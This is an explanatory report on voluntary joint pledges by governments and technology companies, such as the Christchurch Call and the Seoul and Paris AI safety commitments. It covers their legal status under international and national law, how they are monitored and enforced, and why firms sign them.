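# Joint pledges by governments and technology companies: legal status, monitoring and results

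## What joint pledges are and the forms they take

A joint pledge is a non-binding public commitment that governments and companies make together, or that companies make under a government's sponsorship. The practice is recent in technology. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Six months later, France and New Zealand enlisted governments and internet companies in the Christchurch Call, which concerns terrorist and violent extremist material online. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies on the severe risks of their most advanced models. Another Paris Call, on AI safety and security, followed on 9 November 2026. Oil, mining and private security companies have worked under comparable schemes for longer, in one case since 2000.

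A text of this kind is a non-binding instrument, meaning that those who wrote it did not intend to create obligations enforceable under international law. A pledge may use the word "commit" throughout, and a president may sign it, without anyone taking on a legal duty. The governments behind the Christchurch Call described its contents as "collective, voluntary commitments". Some pledges have signatories and others have supporters, but neither word implies a legal obligation. France chose "supporters" for the 2018 Paris Call. The Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021) counts 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 civil society bodies and 706 companies as supporters.

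### Why governments use them

Only the companies that control a technology can take some of the measures governments want. On 15 March 2019, terrorist attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people, and the violence was meant to spread online. A government can outlaw such footage, but only the platforms can block an upload or change how livestreaming works. Governments are in the same position with AI, because no ministry could build mechanisms from outside a company to shut down its models. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a call published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to build such mechanisms for models within their control, including during training and internal use.

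Treaties also usually take years, because states must negotiate the text, sign it and then ratify it, each under its own domestic procedure. The Christchurch Call was ready in two months, but that speed limited consultation. *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation* (Badiei, 2024) reports that the governments negotiated the promises bilaterally with the large technology companies, consulted civil society groups only once the text was final, and permitted no changes.

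Pledges also differ from treaties in who can join them. A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, between states, between international organisations, or between the two. A company normally cannot join one, and is bound only through the national laws that states pass to carry it out. A company can, however, join a pledge directly alongside governments. In 2019 Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, presented the Christchurch Call as the first time governments and tech companies had jointly agreed to a set of commitments, according to the announcement in the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations*. This slightly overstates its novelty, since companies were already supporting the 2018 Paris Call, though the Paris Call's aims were much vaguer.

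Some governments will also accept a pledge but refuse a firmer commitment. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," Time reported. Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, and Brookings (2026) inferred from this that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Later events only partly support that inference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions that November, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

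### Three forms

#### One text with separate promises

The Christchurch Call is a single document with three lists of promises. Governments make five, such as enforcing their laws against terrorist content. Online service providers make seven, including taking immediate measures against the livestreaming of attacks and regularly publishing reports on what they detect and remove. Governments and providers make thirteen more jointly, including a process for responding quickly after an attack. Because the lists are separate, a reader can usually tell who was responsible for a promise that was not kept.

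The 2018 Paris Call gives all supporters the same list of nine aims, such as strengthening the security of digital products, without that division. Supporters affirm their "willingness to work together" on these aims. A foreign ministry and a small software firm therefore accept the same text, although several of the aims concern matters that only one of them could influence. The 2026 call on AI again has separate passages for policy makers and developers.

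#### A company text that governments host

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced commitments they had "secured" from sixteen companies, in the words of the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered commitments, all made by the companies. Governments make no commitments in the text, which gives them roles as advisers, recipients of information and, possibly, evaluators.

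The pledge covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from these models. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies can join later. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

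Other hosts have used the same method. The US administration collected promises from AI companies in 2023. In New Delhi, the Indian government announced what Fortune (2026) described as a set of voluntary agreements with two core commitments, endorsed by Indian and global AI companies. The host has considerable influence over what such pledges cover. The New Delhi text stressed sharing data on how people use AI, and Time found that it did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. The next government need not keep a company text sponsored by an earlier one on its agenda.

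#### A standing organisation

The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights guide oil, gas and mining companies on protecting their sites without abusing the people who live nearby. The US State Department's summary, *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* (2012), dates them to 2000 and calls them a multi-stakeholder initiative. Such an initiative is a standing scheme in which governments, companies and civil society groups make decisions together.

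Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024), members belong to one of three pillars, for governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. The full membership tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a motion needs the votes of at least 75 per cent of the participants present or represented in each pillar, so any one pillar can block a motion that the other two support. Each pillar has four votes on the steering committee, however many members it has. These rules are based on a document that disclaims any legally binding obligation under international or domestic law.

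A pledge can move from one form towards another. New Zealand and France ran the secretariat of the Christchurch Call for some years and set up an advisory network for civil society. They have since handed the secretariat to a private foundation, which by 2024 brought together 56 governments, 19 online service providers, 12 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society groups. Badiei argued at the time that the foundation still needed to give those groups a defined role and a say in choosing its board, which is a much stronger arrangement than inviting them to meetings.

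### How a pledge differs from its neighbours

A treaty binds its parties, whatever its title, and normally has an authentic text and an official keeper of the list of parties. Pledges often lack these, and published lists of their signatories can differ, as happened with the 2026 Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands named nine states and nine companies. Its list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and left out the company Sakana AI. Canada noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements, which accounts for the additional states but does not readily explain the company's absence.

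The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not. Anyone judging whether a signatory has kept this pledge must first decide which version to use.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is studying non-binding texts between states as a separate legal topic. Fife (2026), speaking for the Commission's drafting committee, presented five draft conclusions in June 2026.

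A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A government that buys an AI system can write safety terms into the contract and sue if the supplier ignores them. The governments that hosted the Seoul summit made no such purchase, and their announcement of the sixteen companies' pledges gave them no similar right to sue.

In an industry-only code, companies make promises without a government as co-author or sponsor. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter issued one alongside the Christchurch Call, with five actions for each company to take individually and four to take jointly. These were also non-binding. When Wright (2019) looked for the full text, only Microsoft seemed to have published it.

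A code attached to a statute differs from other pledges because it is backed by binding law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are not. Providers that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. In *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, says this gives them less administrative work and more legal certainty. Providers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance another way.

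The line between joint pledges and regulation is not always clear. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The signatories of the 2026 Paris Call commit to comply with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. That promise repeats the law where binding standards already exist, and it is hard to see what it adds where there are none.

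### The main instruments compared

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, one of the older schemes, asks member countries to disclose what their governments earn from oil, gas and mining. Another older scheme, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, sets standards for companies that supply guards and related services, and an association oversees it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unofficially monitors the Seoul commitments through *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of companies that have published a framework.

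| Instrument | Year | Who signs or joins | Who monitors | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights | 2000 | Governments, companies, non-governmental organisations | Fellow members, who receive annual reports | Inactive status, then expulsion |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative | 2003 | Countries; companies and civil society groups share in running it | The initiative, through scored assessments | Suspension, then removal |
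| International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers | 2010 | Security companies; governments and civil society groups join the association | Outside auditors and the association | Suspension or removal from the association |
| Paris Call (cyberspace) | 2018 | States, public authorities, companies, civil society groups | Nobody; supporters agreed to meet again in 2019 | None |
| Christchurch Call | 2019 | Governments and online service providers | No appointed monitor; companies promise public reports | None |
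| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 2024 | AI companies | No appointed monitor; METR keeps an outside tally | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 2026 | States and AI companies, with civil society endorsements | No appointed monitor; developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None |

The technology pledges specify no sanctions. Critics cited by Tech Policy Press say large platforms can disregard the Christchurch commitments without answering to users, shareholders or regulators. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the 2026 call lacked means of enforcement. The older schemes do have sanctions, but these amount to loss of standing, which is milder than a fine. A participant in the Voluntary Principles may also leave at any time, so a company that expects to be expelled can resign first.

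### Five questions for a designer or a judge

Someone drafting a pledge and someone assessing one need answers to the same questions.

1. What does the signature mean? A state and a company stand in different legal positions when they sign the same page, and a promise with no force in international law may still have effects under national law.

2. Why would firms sign? One possible reason is a club good, a benefit that members share and outsiders can be kept from, such as a trusted label. Another is regulatory preemption: voluntary action to make a law less likely, later or weaker. (This is the political sense of the word. Constitutional lawyers use it for something else.) The motive affects the design. A firm that values the label has reason to want cheats thrown out, while a firm that hopes to head off a law may prefer a pledge that looks strict and costs little.

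3. What exactly does each party promise? The Seoul companies undertook to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France, and anybody with a calendar could check. They also agreed that governments should have input on risk thresholds "as appropriate", and it is difficult to imagine catching a company in breach of that.

4. Who checks? Monitoring covers any regular check, by members or outsiders, on whether signatories do what they promised. Validation is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative's scored assessment of a member country against its written Standard. Certification is a finding by an accredited auditor that a company's systems meet a written standard, so a certified company can still behave badly in the field.

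5. What follows a breach? Suspension takes away a member's standing for a time, and removal ends the membership. Neither is available where companies have merely put their names to an announcement and there is no organisation to expel them from. What remains is bad publicity, unless the promise has undergone hardening, its passage into contract, national law or a treaty.

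## What a company's signature does in law

A company's signature on a joint pledge has almost no effect in international law, and no government could enforce the pledge as a treaty. But under the national law of the places where the company does business, a consumer regulator or a shareholder may be able to use the same promise against it.

### Whether the text is a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation" (Article 2(1)(a)). A document titled a "Call" or a "Declaration" can therefore be a treaty, even if it has no ratification procedure. Under Articles 7 and 12, a president, prime minister or foreign minister needs no written authority to represent the state, and signature alone can bind it if the text provides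 for that or the negotiating states agreed that it should. A pledge that a president signs at a summit could be a treaty if it were worded differently.

The difficult part of the definition is usually whether international law governs the agreement, which depends on whether the states meant to be legally bound. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), better known as Qatar v. Bahrain. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute between Bahrain and Qatar. Qatar later relied on those minutes to take the dispute to the Court, and Bahrain objected that they only recorded a negotiation. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never thought he was committing his country to a binding agreement, and that its constitution would not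 have allowed him to.

The Court looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn them up, and declined to consider what either minister had privately intended. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and set out when the dispute could then go to the Court. By fifteen votes to one, the judges held that the minutes were an international agreement creating rights and obligations. Qatar had waited six months to register them with the United Nations, but the Court did not think this showed that Qatar had regarded them as non-binding.

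In 2025, the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that a document with a more impressive title, the "Convention delimiting the land and maritime frontiers", was not a treaty having the force of law. Gabon had relied on the document, which it said the presidents of Gabon and Equatorial Guinea had signed at Bata in 1974 (International Court of Justice, 2025). Together, the two cases suggest that a text's heading is a poor guide to its legal status, but the second case needs to be read with some care. Some members of the International Law Commission pointed out that the judges in 2025 were mainly deciding whether they had a treaty or only a draft of one, according to *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026).

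#### The wording

Drafters show whether they intend a text to be legally binding through their choice of words, and British treaty lawyers have long used different terms for treaties and non-binding memoranda. A treaty sets out "obligations". Its "parties" "agree" that they "shall" do something, and it "enters into force". A non-binding memorandum sets out "commitments" instead, which its "participants" "decide" that they "will" carry out, and it "comes into effect". "Intend to" is weaker still, because it describes a present plan, which the signatory may change.

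Judges do not have to follow the glossary. In Qatar v. Bahrain the Court used the word "commitments" for what the ministers had agreed, and held that these created rights and obligations. A pledge can safely use "commit to" mainly because it also uses words such as "voluntary" and has no clauses on matters such as ratification or the settlement of disputes.

Drafters can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in the text that it is not legally binding. Under the Commission's draft conclusion 5, such a statement is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intent. Fife explained that the word "normally" is there because other provisions may contradict the disclaimer. A text might, for instance, disclaim legal force and then send disputes to a tribunal. Without a disclaimer, lawyers weigh the other evidence as a whole. Members of the Commission stressed that a missing disclaimer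 does not by itself make a text binding.

The Christchurch and Seoul texts both use the word "voluntary". This is a weaker signal than an outright disclaimer, because states also enter treaties voluntarily. A court is unlikely to hold either text to be a treaty, given the rest of the wording, but a drafter who wants to be certain would be safer with an outright disclaimer.

Some texts are harder to classify. Santalova mentions two regional codes against piracy, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment, each of which is by its own terms non-binding except for a single provision. Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on the subject, had thought that one binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty. After members raised these examples, he promised to deal with such exceptions in his commentary. Until he does, a government that wants one binding promise in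 an otherwise non-binding text would be wiser to put it in a separate document.

### Why a company's signature does not make a treaty

A company that signs an agreement alongside governments does not become a party to a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines it, even where the governments intend to bind one another, because the definition covers only agreements between states. The Convention does not apply to agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", but Article 3 preserves whatever legal force those agreements have. International organisations are the usual example. The article does not mention companies, and lawyers disagree about whether a company can be a subject of international law even for limited purposes.

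Article 3 therefore neither gives a company's signature legal force nor rules it out. Under the same article, the Convention's rules still apply between states when another subject of international law joins their agreement. By the same logic, two governments that clearly meant to accept an obligation towards each other should remain bound by it when ten companies also sign.

The older authority on companies is the International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952). In 1932 Iran cancelled the D'Arcy oil concession, and Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council's rapporteur mediated, and Iran and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company signed a new concession in April 1933. The rapporteur reported the settlement and its text to the Council, and both governments expressed satisfaction. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain sued, arguing that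 the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain.

In the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company case of 1952, the International Court of Justice called the company's 1933 agreement with Iran "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party, so it could not claim what Iran owed the company, and Iran could not claim from Britain what the company owed. The League of Nations had taken part in the negotiations and its Council had the text in its records, but neither fact changed this. Iran's only promise to Britain was to negotiate with the company, and it had done so. By nine votes to five, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction.

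The hosts of the Seoul summit were in a position similar to the Council's. They had persuaded companies to make promises and had announced the result, but a government does not acquire treaty rights by brokering or publishing a text. If anything, the Seoul text has weaker legal standing, since Iran and the oil company at least had a contract.

#### The Libyan oil concessions

Some agreements between states and companies come under international law. Libya granted Texaco and California Asiatic Oil a series of concessions between 1955 and 1968, then nationalised them in 1973 and 1974. In Texaco v. Libya (1977), the sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that international law governed the concessions, and he ordered Libya to perform them.

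Dupuy had three reasons. The contracts were governed by the principles common to Libyan and international law or, where there were none, by general principles of law. They provided for international arbitration of disputes. They were also long-term development agreements in which Libya had promised not to alter the companies' rights without their consent. Dupuy did not call the contracts treaties or treat the companies as equal to states. In his view, the companies had only enough international standing to enforce their rights under the contracts. His reasoning remains disputed, and the arbitrators in parallel cases brought by BP and LIAMCO over Libyan nationalisations declined to order performance.

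A pledge has almost nothing in common with those concessions. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments received no oilfield, licence or purchase order in return. The text specifies no governing law, and no tribunal has power to hear a complaint about it. Governments and companies could write a pledge that an arbitrator could enforce, but it would be a contract, and far fewer companies would sign it.

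### Current work on non-binding agreements

The International Law Commission took up non-binding international agreements in 2023 and appointed one of its members, Forteau, as special rapporteur to research the topic and propose drafts. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which are meant to clarify existing practice and do not prescribe how states should write such agreements.

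The definition of non-legally binding international agreements does not cover companies. It covers written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between the two, and a further paragraph extends it to ministries, cities, provinces and state agencies. According to Fife, the drafting committee deliberately left the words "other entities" out of that paragraph because readers might take them to include private entities, which were outside the topic. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) had already excluded contracts under national law, and it shows that the main argument about other signatories concerned rebel movements and armed groups. Austria and Ireland were willing to consider a wider range of participants, while the Netherlands, Türkiye and Bulgaria expressly opposed it.

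The draft conclusions therefore do not cover the Seoul commitments, which only companies made. They may cover the promises that governments make to one another in the Christchurch Call, but not the companies' promises in the same document. A lawyer could still apply the Commission's method of looking for intention to the companies' promises.

The Commission has yet to settle how to decide whether a text without a disclaimer is binding, and what legal effects a non-binding text can have. Forteau is due to propose a list of indicators for the first question in 2027. On the second, Santalova reports that members discussed using non-binding texts to interpret treaties, as evidence in the formation of customary law, and as a step towards a treaty. They were more cautious about estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position on which another state has relied. All of these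 effects concern states. Some members found it paradoxical that non-legal texts could have legal implications.

The Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States, adopted guidelines on binding and non-binding agreements in 2020. The guidelines define a political commitment as a non-binding agreement between states, state institutions "or other actors", which could include companies. But most of the practical guidance concerns how states and their institutions make agreements, and little of it addresses a company's position.

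Some joint pledges may also not be agreements under the guidelines. As Forteau quotes them, an agreement can mean "mutual consent by participants to a commitment regarding future behavior", and mutuality is essential according to the commentary. The governments at Seoul made no commitments. The companies may have made promises to each other, or each may have made the same promise to the public.

### Broken promises as deceptive practices

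A text that is not binding under international law can still bind its participants under national law. Fife noted that the drafting committee had added the words "under international law" to its definition for this reason.

A claim for breach of contract over a pledge usually fails, at least in common-law countries, where a contract needs a bargain and an intention to create legal relations. For example, workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers sued the company over the labour standards in its supplier code, arguing that it had promised to monitor the factories. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2009, holding that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised anyone that it would use it.

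Consumer law can apply to a company's statement even if the company had no duty to make it and it was not part of a bargain. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

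#### Transatlantic data transfers

The FTC has applied this rule for years to promises that closely resemble a pledge. European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Under Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement that began in 2000, an American company could receive such data if it certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a list of privacy principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, but the Data Privacy Framework of 2023 works the same way. Joining is voluntary, and a company that has publicly promised to comply can face enforcement under Section 5 if it does not.

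The FTC says it brought 39 cases under Safe Harbor. In 36 of them it accused companies of falsely claiming to be certified, often because they had let an old certification lapse. Twelve companies settled such charges in January 2014. The other three cases, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged breaches of the privacy principles themselves. The FTC could check a company's name against a list in minutes, but it had to investigate to find out what the company did with its data. A regulator policing a technology pledge would probably bring much the same proportions of cases.

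The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. It must first obtain an order, which typically lasts twenty years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2011 Google accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes sponsored by a government or anyone else. A year later it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code of conduct, a voluntary industry code.

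It is less certain that the FTC could do the same with a promise about severe AI risks. A customer choosing a chatbot may care about privacy but not consider the developer's risk thresholds. The case would be easier if the company cited its participation in the pledge when advertising to customers, particularly businesses that ask suppliers about safety.

#### Kasky v. Nike

A company can also be sued over statements made outside its advertisements, as Nike was in California. In the 1990s critics accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying and mistreating workers. Nike responded in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletics directors, stating among other things that its suppliers paid workers the wages that local law required. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998 under state laws against unfair competition and false advertising.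 Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitutional protection of free speech covered its statements.

The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky in 2002 by four votes to three. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which loses its constitutional protection if it is false or misleading, because Nike was a commercial speaker making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue. The parties settled that September, before any court had decided whether Nike's statements were untrue. Under the settlement, Nike paid $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

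Kasky v. Nike helps future claimants less than its fame suggests. Kasky sued without claiming any loss of his own, which California then allowed people to do on behalf of the public. Voters changed that in 2004, and a private claimant under the same laws must now have lost money or property. Nike responded to the 2002 ruling by withholding its next corporate responsibility report from the public. This matters for pledges that rely on companies to report on themselves, because a company with something to hide can reduce its legal risk by publishing less.

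#### The European rule on codes of conduct

European consumer law deals with voluntary codes more directly. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company that breaks a code of conduct it has undertaken to follow can be found to have misled consumers. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than an aspiration. The company must also have indicated to consumers that the code binds it, and the breach must be likely to affect what they buy. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always unfair under the directive.

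The directive applies to codes of conduct that the law does not impose, so a promise can be enforceable under it without being legally binding in itself. It is debatable whether a text that governments helped to write counts as a code of conduct, and whether companies that call their commitments voluntary have undertaken to be bound by them.

### Statements to investors

Shareholders, by contrast, complain that the company misled them into paying too much for their shares. Under US securities law, an investor suing for fraud must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that the investor lost money as a result. A pledge can become part of such a case when the company repeats it in an annual report, prospectus or sustainability report.

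Regulators can act against a company over statements of this kind, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did against the Brazilian mining company Vale. Vale's dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The Commission accused Vale of assuring investors, in its sustainability reports among other places, that it followed the "strictest international practices" on dam safety and that all its dams were certified as stable, when it had obtained the certificates improperly. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million. The legal question was whether Vale had told investors the truth, regardless of whether those international practices were binding on it.

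Hewlett-Packard fared better in court over its code of ethics. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken the company's standards of conduct, and the share price fell. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by publishing and praising an ethics code that Hurd was ignoring. A US appeals court rejected that argument in 2017, saying that such a code is inherently aspirational and that Hewlett-Packard had never promised that everyone would comply with it.

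The two cases differ mostly in how specific the company's statement was. "All our dams are certified as stable" is a statement of fact that an investigator can test, whereas "We expect our people to behave ethically" states only an expectation, which investors know some people won't meet.

### Pledges as evidence of reasonable care

A person who suffers harm may sue for negligence without having read the pledge. They must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a pledge can help show what a careful company would have done. If twenty leading AI developers have promised to assess their models for severe risks before releasing them, a developer that skipped the assessment will have trouble arguing that nobody in the industry thought it necessary.

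Such evidence does not settle whether a company was negligent. In The T.J. Hooper, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these tugs liable because a whole industry may take less care than prudence requires. A developer could likewise keep every promise in a pledge and still be negligent. A company that promises more than reasonable care demands is also not automatically negligent if it fails to keep that promise.

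A public promise can also affect which company in a group is legally responsible. When Zambian villagers sued over pollution from a copper mine, they sued the British parent company, Vedanta, as well as the local subsidiary. Parent companies are not normally liable for what their subsidiaries do, but in 2019 the UK Supreme Court let the case proceed in England, partly because Vedanta had published material in which it appeared to take responsibility for environmental standards across the group. The court decided only that the claim was arguable, and the parties later settled. Similar reasoning could apply to a technology group that signs a pledge in the parent company's name and develops its models in a subsidiary.

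A court may hold a company to non-binding standards even if the company has not signed up to them. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, relying in part on the United Nations' non-binding principles on business and human rights. The court said these principles were so widely accepted that it did not matter whether Shell had committed itself to them. An appeal court set aside the order in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty of care to limit its emissions.

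### How far vague wording protects a signatory

"Non-binding" therefore means only that nobody can sue a signatory simply for breaking the pledge. The laws on deception, securities fraud and negligence still apply, even if the pledge contains a disclaimer. Forteau notes that an annex to the 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine disclaims rights and obligations under both domestic and international law. The same wording in a company's pledge would help it against a claim for breach of contract, but would be of little use if the company had told its customers something false.

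The better defence is that most pledges are too vague to be false. Hewlett-Packard won on that basis, and a promise to involve governments "as appropriate" would probably be just as safe. But the defence does not always work. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola in Washington, DC, accusing it of presenting itself as sustainable while producing enormous amounts of plastic waste. A judge dismissed the suit because he considered the company's statements aspirational. In 2024 the appeal court reinstated it, holding that even general and aspirational statements can mislead consumers about what a company is doing. That decision concerned one city's unusually broad consumer law and settled only that the case could go ahead.

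Timing gives signatories another defence. A promise about the future is not a lie merely because the company later breaks it. In a fraud case, the claimant generally has to show that the company did not mean the promise when it made it, which is difficult without internal documents. A company that signed in good faith in 2024 and changed its mind in 2026 has broken its word, but it may not have deceived anyone. (A legislature can close this gap by creating a separate duty, as California has done by penalising large AI developers that breach their own published safety frameworks.)

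The defence is much weaker once the company says that it is keeping the promise. "We assessed this model in line with our commitments" is either true or false when the company says it, unlike "we will assess our models for severe risks", which is about the future. Most of the FTC's Safe Harbor cases were about claims of present or past compliance. A pledge that requires signatories to publish regular, specific statements of compliance therefore gives regulators and claimants far more statements that they can challenge than one that requires only a signature, even if both carry the same disclaimer.

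## Why firms sign and why some stay out

A company that signs a pledge has to pay for what it promised, and regulators and shareholders may later use its statements against it, but companies still sign. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls on their models, independent auditors to assess those controls, and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Signing can add little expense, and some of these were steps the companies were already taking or had promised before.

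It is harder to explain why firms sign pledges that are burdensome to keep. Most of the evidence comes from environmental programmes, which have existed for decades and recruited enough companies for researchers to compare members with non-members. Technology pledges are fewer and newer, so what follows applies to them partly by analogy.

### Reputation with customers, staff and investors

Many customers would rather deal with a responsible company, but they cannot see how it handles its waste or tests its software. A company can announce a good policy and drop it a year later. A pledge with common rules is somewhat easier to believe, because no single member can rewrite it. In *Green Clubs*, their review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) regard this credibility as the main benefit of membership.

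The evidence that shoppers reward good conduct is mixed. In an experiment that Potoski and Prakash cite, women were more likely to buy clothes after learning that they were made under a programme to reduce water pollution. The same information made no difference to men, or to anyone shopping in outlet stores. Business customers seem to matter more. By 2010, 250,000 facilities in 155 countries were participating in ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Firms adopted it more readily when it was already widespread in the countries they exported to. An AI developer that sells to banks is probably more like those exporters than a clothes retailer.

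Staff can press a company into a public promise too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI. No government co-signed those principles, so the episode is only indirect evidence about joint pledges.

Investors worry about accidents, including those at other companies. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care to protect its shared reputation. The largest companies led it, and Potoski and Prakash argue that such firms have the most to lose when a competitor disgraces the industry. AI companies had a similar problem in September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'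 safety commitments*, Duball linked public concern partly to a flood of cybersecurity incidents involving AI.

### Club goods

A better reputation for the whole industry also benefits companies that did nothing to earn it. Prakash and Potoski adapted club theory from the economist James Buchanan's 1965 work to explain how a voluntary programme can avoid this problem.

A voluntary programme's label is a club good. It is excludable because only members may display it, and non-rival because one company's use of it takes nothing from the others. Companies earn the label mostly by doing what the programme requires, rather than by paying a fee as golf club members do.

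Whether the label is worth having depends partly on the entry standards, which set out what a member must do. Stricter standards make the label more impressive but also more expensive to earn, so fewer firms join. A label becomes better known as more companies use it, but if every company in the industry has it, it no longer helps customers tell the careful ones from the rest. LEED, an American scheme for certifying green buildings, deals with this by awarding four grades, from Certified to Platinum.

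The other kind of rule is enforcement. Potoski and Prakash call the tools "swords" and list three: outside audits, publication of information, and sanctions. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they point out that a firm decides whether to join and then whether to follow the rules or shirk. Enforcement is necessary because enough shirking will ruin the label for everyone.

Governments that run clubs can offer members lighter regulation as well as a good reputation. Yet Nash, who studied environmental clubs run by government bodies, found that the programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to their design. A plausible explanation is that officials ask a lot of a company before they agree to regulate it more lightly.

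### Heading off a law

Companies may also sign to make a law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard model of this. Firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, firms and consumers compete to influence what the law will require.

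In this model, voluntary restraint prevents a law by reducing what consumers still stand to gain from one. Once that gain is smaller than the cost of organising, consumers don't campaign, so firms can offer less than the law would have required. Consumers are not necessarily worse off, because they get some of the improvement without paying for a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American data about toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. This fits the idea that firms act to preempt regulation, though people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on companies in other ways, such as boycotts.

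The model assumes that a modest voluntary step weakens demand for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning about relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. This is more surprising for the activists and officials, whom one would expect to be harder to placate than the average voter. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, but in a real campaign for a law, critics of the programme would also point out how little it required.

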